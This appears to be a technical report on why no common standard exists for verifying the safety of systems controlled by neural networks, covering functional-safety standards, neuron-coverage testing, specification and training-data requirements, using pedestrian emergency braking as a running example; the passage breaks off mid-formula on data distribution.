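# The lack of a common standard for verifying the safety of systems controlled by neural networks

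## What safety standards ask for and what a neural network is

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product's makers should do, and what evidence they should produce, so that others can accept the product as safe. Aircraft, cars, trains, industrial machines and medical devices all have such standards. Most of them assume that engineers write the software in these products line by line, from a written description of what it has to do. A neural network, by contrast, is a function with many numerical parameters, sometimes billions, which a training program sets by working through data. Developers now use networks to find pedestrians in camera images, help interpret medical scans and guide drones, but no single standard states what evidence shows that a physical system relying on a neural network is safe.

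This report uses "safe" in its engineering sense, which is narrower than the sense used in most public discussion of AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) limits safety concerns to physical harm to people, property and the environment, and excludes fairness and privacy.

### Standards, laws and regulators

Many standards used worldwide come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, whose experts sit on technical committees and draft standards by consensus. Industry associations also write standards. Aviation software, for example, follows DO-178C, which the American association RTCA publishes. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent document.

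The main ISO and IEC documents on AI in safety functions all carry one of three labels weaker than International Standard, the name ISO reserves for its core documents. A Technical Specification covers work that is still developing, or on which the committee cannot yet agree. A Technical Report provides information and contains no requirements. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent need quickly, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years.

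Laws and regulations are binding, but they usually state a broad requirement and leave the detail open. Standards are not binding by themselves, and gain force when a regulator announces that following them will count as compliance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, does this for DO-178C. It describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying, and adds that an applicant who chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator's version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), states that an applicant who chooses another means must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for it. Following the standard is therefore voluntary but easier in practice. Where regulators have accepted no standard for a technology, every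 applicant has to argue its own case.

The European Union has a more formal version of the same arrangement. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* describes how the Commission asks one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard and then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is then presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard aims to cover. Manufacturers may still choose another technical solution. *Presumption of conformity*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, warns that publication in the Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

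The word "standard" has a different meaning in American car law, where the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are binding law written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The National Academies note that the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end.

A guideline is weaker than any of these because it gives advice and sets no requirement that an assessor could check. A research method is instead a way to produce evidence. For example, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simulated car steered by a neural network never leaves the road, given limits on wind and sensor error. A standard would have to specify when a manufacturer needs such evidence and what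 else must accompany it.

### From hazard to test

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a good example of how safety engineering proceeds, because it is familiar and depends heavily on one neural network. A camera films the road ahead, the network marks the pedestrians in each image, and conventional software estimates whether the car is about to hit one of them. If so, and the driver has not reacted, the car brakes by itself.

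NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the standard requires most new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph, by September 2029. In March 2026 the government told a court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. The standard sets the same performance requirements for the vehicle whether a neural network or hand-written code detects the pedestrian. Passing every prescribed test therefore does not establish how a car's network will behave on other streets.

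Engineers begin with hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a Technical Report, takes its terms from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe system can therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. That depends on the use; the National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

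The braking function has at least two hazards. The car can fail to brake for a person in the road, or it can brake hard for no reason and be hit by the car behind. If the designers make the network report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms.

The analysis produces an integrity level, which sets how much rigour is required. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The car standard ISO 26262 has automotive levels (ASIL) from A up to D. Aviation's development assurance levels (DAL) use the reverse order, with A for software whose failure would be catastrophic. A higher level generally means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on the design.

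Next the engineers turn the hazard into requirements that can be tested. To use illustrative figures, a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, might be able to slow by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres. If half a second passes between the camera image and full braking, the car covers another 10 metres. The network must therefore report the pedestrian at a distance of 35 metres or more.

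In conventional development, designers then divide the requirement among components, and programmers write code for each. Testing proceeds in the opposite direction, from single pieces of code to the assembled components and finally to trials of the whole vehicle against the original safety goal. Engineers call this the V-model because they draw it as a letter V. Its strength is that every test checks a requirement and a reviewer can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves, but a trained network has no such pieces of code to trace.

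The V-model includes both verification, which shows that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which shows that those requirements are the right ones for the system's real use. Suppose the requirement for the braking network covers only walking adults at 35 metres, and the network passes every test of it, so verification succeeds. If the car then drives past a school where children ride scooters into the road, the requirement was wrong, and further testing against it would not have exposed the gap.

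Safety also differs from reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time without failing. A braking function that switches itself off in every heavy shower and alerts the driver is unreliable, but it may be safe enough if the driver was in control the whole time. A braking function that works for ten years without a fault is reliable, but it is dangerous if it brakes sharply for the shadow of every bridge because its designers never considered shadows.

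Safety engineering developed to deal with failures. When systems were all hardware, the main worry was parts that break at random. Software does not wear out, so engineers turned to systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and disappear only when someone changes the design or the process behind it. The bridge shadow does not fit either category well, because every component does what its makers intended. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities. Much of what goes wrong with neural networks is of this kind.

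### How a neural network works and where it sits

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the braking example, the first layer receives the brightness values of the camera's pixels, and the last layer outputs positions in the image, each with a score for "pedestrian". The weights and constants are the network's parameters and are written together as $\theta$. The network is then a function $f_\theta$ that turns an image $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$.

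Training is the search for a good $\theta$. In the commonest form, supervised learning, people first collect images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and attach to each the correct answer $y_i$, for instance a box around every pedestrian. A loss function $\ell$ turns the difference between the network's output and the correct answer into a number, which grows when the network misses an object, gives it the wrong label or puts it in the wrong place. The training program then tries to make the average loss small:

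$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training algorithm typically starts from random parameters. It calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss on a batch of images, makes those changes, and repeats this step many times. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Each component in a conventional design has a written functional specification, but the specification for a learned component is, as the National Academies put it, a set of training examples.

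Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss of zero on the training data would guarantee nothing about images from later drives. Statistical theory gives bounds on the loss for new data, but the National Academies observe that the assumptions behind those bounds fail in practice.

Whether a network's parameters can change once it is in use matters a good deal for approval. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, distinguish offline training, which ends before the system goes into use, from online training, which continues during operation. After offline training, the network is a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can examine it in advance. A network that keeps learning during operation becomes different from the one the assessor examined.

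The network is only one part of a cyber-physical system, in which sensors pass information to a controller, which makes decisions that actuators such as brakes or pumps carry out. In the braking example, the network handles perception by identifying what is in front of the camera, and conventional software decides what to do. In the wind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the network handles control. It takes the current and previous position readings and returns a change of velocity. Some developers of self-driving cars have trained a single network to do both, turning raw camera images into driving actions. The network's place in the system determines which requirements can be stated exactly. "Stay within the road's edges" can be written mathematically because it is a condition on a few numbers. This is much harder for "detect every pedestrian", which is a condition on millions of pixels,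 and nobody has exactly defined the images to which it applies.

Developers of neural networks usually report accuracy, the share of test examples that the network gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety, partly because it gives every mistake the same weight. Two networks may each be right 97 percent of the time, with one confusing vans and lorries and the other missing people in dark coats at night. Typical safety targets also allow far fewer errors. The National Academies compare the 97 percent that a 2019 network scored on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the error rate of $10^{-9}$ that they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because accuracy counts errors per image while safety targets usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. Even so, a camera that takes thirty images a second produces 108,000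 an hour, and a network that gets 3 percent of them wrong makes 3,240 errors. Most would do no harm, since the next image often corrects them and the street is usually empty. How many would do harm depends on the rest of the system, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

### What would count as a common standard

A common standard could be one document or a linked set. Conventional electronics already have a linked set, in which IEC 61508 gives basic requirements and other standards adapt them to cars or industrial machinery. A standard for neural networks has to pass four tests to count as a common standard.

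1. **Industries.** It applies to aircraft, road vehicles, machines and medical devices alike, directly or through linked documents that share its concepts.
2. **Kinds of network.** It covers large perception networks as well as small controllers, and either covers networks that go on learning in use or states plainly that they may not be used.
3. **Integrity levels.** It states what evidence is sufficient at each level, up to the functions whose failure would kill many people.
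4. **Stages of life.** It runs from the first requirements through data collection, training and testing to operation, updates and withdrawal from service.

As of December 2026, no document meets all four. The 2024 Technical Report from ISO/IEC applies across industries but sets no requirements, and it notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A successor that will set requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, describes a document for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed only in April 2026. Road vehicles have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, while the aviation rules that EASA (2026) describes are still proposals. The maker of the braking function therefore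 has several partial documents to work from, but none specifies when the evidence about its network is enough for every industry, level of danger and stage of the system's life.

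## Why standards for conventional software do not fit a trained network

If the maker of the braking function applied the standards for conventional software as they stand, passing their checks would show little about how the neural network behaves. The standard for cars is ISO 26262-6, the software part of the car standard, and its counterparts are IEC 61508-3 in industry and DO-178C in aviation. All three rely on engineers tracing code to requirements, people reviewing the design, and tests that exercise the program's structure. The code that runs a neural network can pass most of these checks, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights.

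Aviation standards for conventional systems rest on assumptions that do not hold for machine learning. In 2019, SAE International, which writes standards for aircraft and cars, formed a joint committee on AI with EUROCAE. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as AIR6988 or ER-022, reviews the standards used to approve airborne and ground systems and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. According to a later presentation by the committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), these standards assume that engineers work from requirements and knowledge, that people design the system so that others can understand and audit it, and that the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, data drive the design, people cannot directly understand the result,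 and nobody can trace the low-level design directly to the system's purpose. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports the committee's conclusion that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

### Traceability and review

Traceability means an engineer should be able to find the code that fulfils any requirement and the requirement that justifies any line of code. Code with no requirement behind it may do something nobody intended.

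Suppose the maker of the braking function adds a requirement to recognise people in wheelchairs. In a conventional program, a programmer would write new code, and a reviewer could read it and confirm that the rest had not changed. With a network, the developers add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data and retrain it, which may alter every weight. No identifiable group of weights handles wheelchairs. The developers also can't tell from the weights whether the network still recognises children as well as before, so they have to repeat the tests for children.

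Some traceability remains possible outside the network. ISO/IEC's Technical Report of 2024 points to standards for sensors that detect people, which divide the function into measurable parts, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply such a requirement whatever technology the sensor uses, if someone can write it down. They can also trace each version of a network back to the data and training run that produced it, as EASA's guidance proposes. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that these records help engineers find the cause of an anomaly, but the records do not connect any weight to a requirement.

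Review is limited in a similar way. The Technical Report goes through the techniques listed in IEC 61508-3 and comments on the use of each with AI. For coding standards, which are rules on how programmers may write code, it distinguishes the general-purpose libraries that can run any network from the trained model. The rules apply to the libraries, but applying them to the model is "very difficult". A file of ten million weights contains no logic for a reviewer to approve or reject.

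Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control software. The most common theme, with 31 papers, was interpretation, which aims to make networks easier to understand. Most of these papers explained single decisions or produced pictures of a network's inner layers, and the reviewers judged such work "not meaningful for safety assurance". An explanation of why a network recognised one pedestrian does not show that it will recognise the next. Zhang and Li saw more promise in translating a whole network into something readable, such as a decision tree, but found few attempts, mostly on small networks.

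### How one test can cover all of a network's code

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. DO-178C requires more coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Level D requires no structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

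Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage to find what the tests missed. If no test has executed the line of a braking program that warns the driver in heavy rain, engineers can examine that line to determine whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

A network's code gives them no such lead. It repeats the same few multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero for every unit. A toy network with two hidden units shows the effect. It has to decide whether a person is standing in front of a wall, given the brightness $a$ of one patch of the image and the brightness $b$ of the wall around it, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Everyone in the training pictures wore light clothes, and training has produced these weights:

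$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a - b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b - a), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

The system reports a person when the score $s$ is above 0.3.

| Scene | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $s$ | Report | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a white coat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | person | yes |
| Damp patch on the wall | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | nobody | yes |
| Person in a dark coat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | nobody | no |

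Testing with the white coat alone executes every line of the network's code. If the same line computes the maximum for both units, this one test also produces both of its outcomes, since one unit receives a positive number and the other a negative one. Coverage is complete, yet the network misses people in dark coats. The fault is the weight on $h_2$, which is −1 where +1 would have worked. Correcting it changes a number in a data file and leaves the code unchanged.

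A reviewer would spot the mistake in a network with two hidden units, but not in one with ten million. The coverage problem also occurs in large networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage in most of the systems they tested.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting units, which they call neurons, instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test drives its output above a chosen threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, where $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, the neuron coverage is

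$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : f_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In the toy network, with a threshold of zero and only the hidden units counted, the white coat test covers 50 percent of the units and adding the damp patch test raises coverage to 100 percent. The network still has the fault, even though coverage is complete and both tests pass.

In large networks, the random inputs that had executed all the code activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, so there was good reason to hope that activating more of them would reveal errors. Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary tests rarely include unusual combinations, such as a face with a red nose, and so leave much of what a network has learned untested. Their tool alters images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody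 has to label the image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left for one image, but turned right and into the guardrail when the tool darkened the image slightly.

Since the search rewarded disagreement as well as coverage, these results could not show how much coverage had contributed. Later experiments tried to separate the two effects. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods and 19 empirical studies. In an early empirical study, from 2019, Li and colleagues concluded that high-coverage tests found errors largely because they were designed to mislead the network. On natural images, they found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the rate of errors. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which just 25 random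 inputs reached close to 100 percent neuron coverage, and describes wrong behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) ran one of the more direct tests of neuron coverage, using four sets of images and nine networks. They generated altered images, separated those that raised coverage from those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. The two groups produced networks of similar quality, with no statistically significant difference. The coverage-guided method also found fewer errors than gradient-based methods, which use the network's weights to calculate pixel changes that will mislead it. Yang's team measured quality mainly by resistance to misleading images, so their result is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. Coverage guidance did expose some weaknesses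 that the gradient-based methods missed, since retraining on the errors found by either kind of method did not fix those found by the other.

Other researchers instead measure surprise coverage, which compares the pattern of neuron outputs for a test image with the patterns that the training images produced. It rises as the tests include images that differ from the training data by varying amounts. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Yan and others compared test sets of equal size and found that surprise coverage rose with the share of misleading images, while the neuron counts did not. Simple neuron coverage better reflected how many kinds of object a test set contained. A second study that year also suggested that the earlier measures do not reflect both properties well.

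A newer measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, dates from 2023 and dispenses with thresholds. It uses the variance of the neurons' outputs, meaning how widely they spread, and how the outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show with simple arithmetic why this is a problem. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. If the engineers add two tests with outputs +5 and −5, it becomes

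$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

so coverage falls although nobody has removed a test. The inventors of the measure had dealt with this by counting a test only when it raises the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by as much as 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough. Their wider objection applies to any coverage measure: a set of tests made up only of extreme cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour.

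A standard would need a measure, a required value for each integrity level, and evidence that networks that reach that value are safer. After nine years of research, none of the three exists. Guo and colleagues found no agreement even on how to evaluate a coverage measure. Most of the work concerns image recognition, and little of it covers newer designs such as vision transformers. They recommend measures tied more closely to the purpose of the test, including measures of how well the tests cover the possible inputs and outputs.

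### What has changed since the first reviews

Zhang and Li also compared their 83 papers with nine properties that safety software should have under IEC 61508-3. They found that the standard's main testing and verification activities still made sense for networks, but most needed new techniques. Correctness, completeness, fault tolerance and freedom from built-in faults had received the most attention. Only three papers contributed to repeatability, and none addressed a precisely defined test configuration or defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Pei's tool depends on that independence, because if a faulty sensor leads all the networks to make the same mistake, their outputs match and the tool reports nothing.

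There is far more research now than when Zhang and Li counted seven papers on whether tests are complete. The survey by Guo and colleagues covers 89 on coverage-guided testing alone. Zhang and Li also complained that research methods were weakly connected to safety standards, and ISO/IEC's entry-by-entry commentary on IEC 61508-3 provides some connections. For example, to address common-cause failure, it advises using different training data, algorithms and hardware for networks that check one another. This advice is not a requirement, and the commentary covers only AI components that can comply with existing standards.

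In aviation, the FAA and EASA have accepted the committee's 2021 diagnosis. The committee published a shared vocabulary in December 2024 and has been drafting a machine learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to sit between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. The new standard is meant to leave the older ones unchanged and add the evidence about data and training that they lack.

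### Whether IEC 61508 rules out AI

Engineers often say that IEC 61508 advises against AI. They usually mean that IEC 61508-3 does not recommend AI at any level above SIL 1, as *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, states. Zhang and Li likewise concluded that the standard could not be applied to neural networks, because it did not recommend AI technologies.

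The entry behind this claim seems narrower. IEC 61508-3 has a table of techniques for software architecture, and ISO/IEC give the full name of the relevant row as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Nearby rows include error-detecting codes, retrying after a fault and graceful degradation, in which a system drops less important functions to keep the vital ones running. These are all ways for a system to cope with its own faults, so the row most naturally refers to using AI to correct faults, and does not settle whether a network may be used to detect pedestrians. "Not recommended" is also weaker than the outright ban in some other standards.

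The narrower reading does not help a manufacturer much, because a network would still have to meet the standard's other expectations, including those on coding rules and traceability, and the standard does not explain how. The car standard, ISO 26262, leaves the same gap. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that ISO 26262 never explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

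A new edition of IEC 61508, last revised in 2010, is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of the third edition of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. ISO/IEC had said that the row on AI was under review, but IEC's lists of main changes for Part 3 and for Part 7, which describes the individual techniques, do not mention AI. Part 3 will have a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase refers to conventional programs that engineers adapt to a particular site by filling in data, so the annex may have nothing to do with machine learning.

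### The argument that a frozen network is ordinary software

A network trained offline is a fixed calculation once it is in use, so it is less strange than many of these difficulties can make it sound. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE say that "an ML model is software" once deployed, and that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

If the software and hardware carry out the calculation in the same way each time, a trained network does not behave at random, and engineers can repeat a test and reproduce a failure. They can keep the weights under version control like any other file, and use the conventional standards to check that the code multiplies correctly, finishes in time and stays within its memory. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the move from the powerful computers used for training to the small ones on board an aircraft as a source of subtle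 discrepancies, which engineers can examine by comparing the outputs of the two versions.

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so it always gives the same output for the same input. But a car almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so safety depends on how the network treats images that nobody has tested. Even a tiny picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has $2^{784}$ possible versions, or about $10^{236}$. Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test, but engineers can see from the code which inputs a program treats alike. If a program uses the distance to a pedestrian only to check whether it is below 35 metres, a few tests on either side of 35 can stand for all the others. Engineers cannot group a perception network's inputs this way. The steering network that turned into the guardrail gave a repeatable output for each picture, yet no one looking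 at the two pictures would have expected opposite turns. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs at once, but only for properties that somebody can state exactly.

The best practical support for the argument comes from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, Collins used a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed on a way to approve it under existing processes without relaxing the usual software requirements. Collins also had to describe the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and training process, and to supply test results on its performance. Much of that evidence goes beyond what DO-178C requires.

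The function was also a favourable case. Collins chose it for its low risk, since the pilot makes the decision, and it was rated level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C sets any requirements. At that level the standard does not require structural coverage or tracing of source code to detailed requirements, so the main difficulties with networks did not arise. Because the network replaced an existing algorithm, engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. A pedestrian detector is riskier, because a pedestrian it misses may be killed, and its maker has no such algorithm to compare with.

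## Specifying the task, the operating conditions and the data

To verify the braking function, its maker needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Detect every pedestrian" is too vague, and it is hard to make exact.

### Why a table can serve as a specification and "pedestrian" cannot

People can usually tell whether an image shows a pedestrian, but they cannot write down the rule they use, and they may disagree about a figure six pixels high in fog. A definition such as "an upright shape between one and two metres tall with two legs" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a van, but includes a shop-window dummy. Each change to the rule creates new exceptions. The rule also has to work on brightness values, which are very different for the same person at noon and at dusk. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a large gap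 between the concept in such a specification and the data the system receives.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers specify each component's safety requirements completely. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". It proposes relaxing the assumption for such functions and requiring partial specifications where possible.

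The task of a neural network can be specified exactly in some systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. The ACAS X family of systems takes a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, and looks up advice such as "climb" in a table that engineers computed in advance. The table is too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. If $T(s)$ is the table's advice for situation $s$, the specification for the network $f_\theta$ is $f_\theta(s) = T(s)$ for every entry, and a computer can check them all. Whether the table's advice is good is a separate question for validation.

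### Partial substitutes for a complete specification

To specify a perception network's task, developers can use a performance target, a set of properties that must always hold, or the training data. Each covers part of what a complete specification would.

A performance target sets the highest error rate allowed within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the braking function, it might allow the network to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 at 35 metres, by day or night, on dry or wet roads. People label the test images, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say such a specification should also cover features such as pose, clothing and how much of the person is hidden, and give a detection range and limits on uncertainty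 and timing for each driving scenario.

The weakness of a single target is that it averages over conditions. If $p_c$ is the share of encounters that happen in condition $c$ and $r_c$ is the miss rate there, the overall miss rate is

$$r = \sum_c p_c\, r_c$$

Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 200 by night. If 10 percent of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.00059$, which meets the target. For a taxi with 60 percent of its encounters at night, the network's rate is 0.00304, about three times the target. A target therefore means little without a validated operational design domain (ODD) and a known distribution of inputs, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues.

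An assessor also needs to know which kind of error occurred, such as a missed danger or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad studied records of a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out a planned manoeuvre, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). They found that records that do not separate these two errors can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their method also treats each set of conditions separately, for example dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds.

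In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that safety requirements apply to the whole vehicle, while performance targets apply to a component, and that safety arguments often don't show how the target was derived from the requirement. In the braking example, the next image often corrects a single miss, but missing the same person in 15 consecutive images delays detection by half a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres. The target should therefore limit consecutive misses, which a per-image error rate does not do.

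Properties that must always hold are easier to write exactly. Robustness, the best-known example, requires that if the network reports a person in image $x$, it also reports that person in every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Engineers could also require that a mirrored image produces mirrored results, or that a reported person does not jump five metres between two images. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that robustness has a natural mathematical form, while the requirement to detect everything that matters for control does not. These three properties can rule out certain kinds of error, but they do not express what the braking function is for, since a network that never reports anybody satisfies all of them.

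The training data expresses the purpose better, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls it "effectively an encoding of the requirements". But unlike a specification, a training set covers only the cases listed in it. If the images show people walking and riding bicycles, but nobody pushing one, two networks can match every label and still classify a person pushing a bicycle differently. The data does not determine which network is right. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* therefore recommends a written specification for the training set, so that somebody can check the data against it.

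### From operating conditions to data requirements

That written specification starts from the ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into parameters with their ranges, such as speed or rainfall, and the relations between them, such as how safe landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can often state the ranges, but the relations are much harder to define in advance.

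ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODDs of road vehicles, uses a table that marks each condition as included or excluded. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) adapt this format for aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, and point out that the format treats any condition missing from the table as having no effect on the system. If the table for the braking function omits clothing, whoever wrote it has in effect claimed that clothing makes no difference, and needs evidence for that claim.

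To turn the table into data requirements, engineers can divide each parameter into a few classes and count the combinations. With 5 kinds of weather, 4 light levels, 6 types of road and 10 kinds of pedestrian, there are

$$5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 10 = 1{,}200$$

cells. Fifty test images for each would make 60,000, which is a manageable number. But the grid leaves out a good deal. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tests pedestrian detection separately at night and in five other difficult situations: when a vehicle may hide the person, when the person is small or distant, and when the image has motion blur, glare or a dense crowd. Adding those five as yes-or-no conditions multiplies the number of cells by 32, to 38,400.

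Engineers can test fewer cells by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. The original grid contains 224 pairs, such as rain with darkness or darkness with a child, and 60 well-chosen cells are enough to include them all. In its aviation guidance, EASA anticipates this kind of coverage. However, a test set that includes every pair may still contain no child on a rural road in the rain at night.

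A grid omits any condition that its designers did not think of, and they may also remove cells that they wrongly believe to be impossible. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, notes that pedestrians may appear even on highways, where they are not legally allowed. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to search for such omissions. One model proposes situations, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the system in those that remain. The program then generates variations of the situations that caused problems. This can reveal gaps in a specification, but it can't show that none are left.

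### Completeness, representativeness and label accuracy

Data is complete if it covers all the required conditions, and representative if those conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in real use. Label accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. ISO/PAS 8800 lists completeness, representativeness and accuracy among nine properties that data should have. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) singles out representativeness because it depends on how the whole data set compares with the world, so checking items one by one cannot establish it.

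Data can have one of these properties without the others. If the developers collect 50 images for each of the 1,200 cells, the data is complete for the grid but not representative, because a rural road in a snowstorm at night has as many images as a city street on a dry afternoon. If they record a month of ordinary driving instead, the proportions may be right for that month, but many cells will be empty. A sensible developer would probably use extra rare cases to train the network and find its weaknesses, and a representative sample to estimate how often it fails.

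Collision-avoidance data from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) shows the difference in practice. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. They divided the altitude difference between two aircraft into 100 bins, and found data in about 90 percent of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread widely over a range of 2,800 feet in each direction. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

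$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

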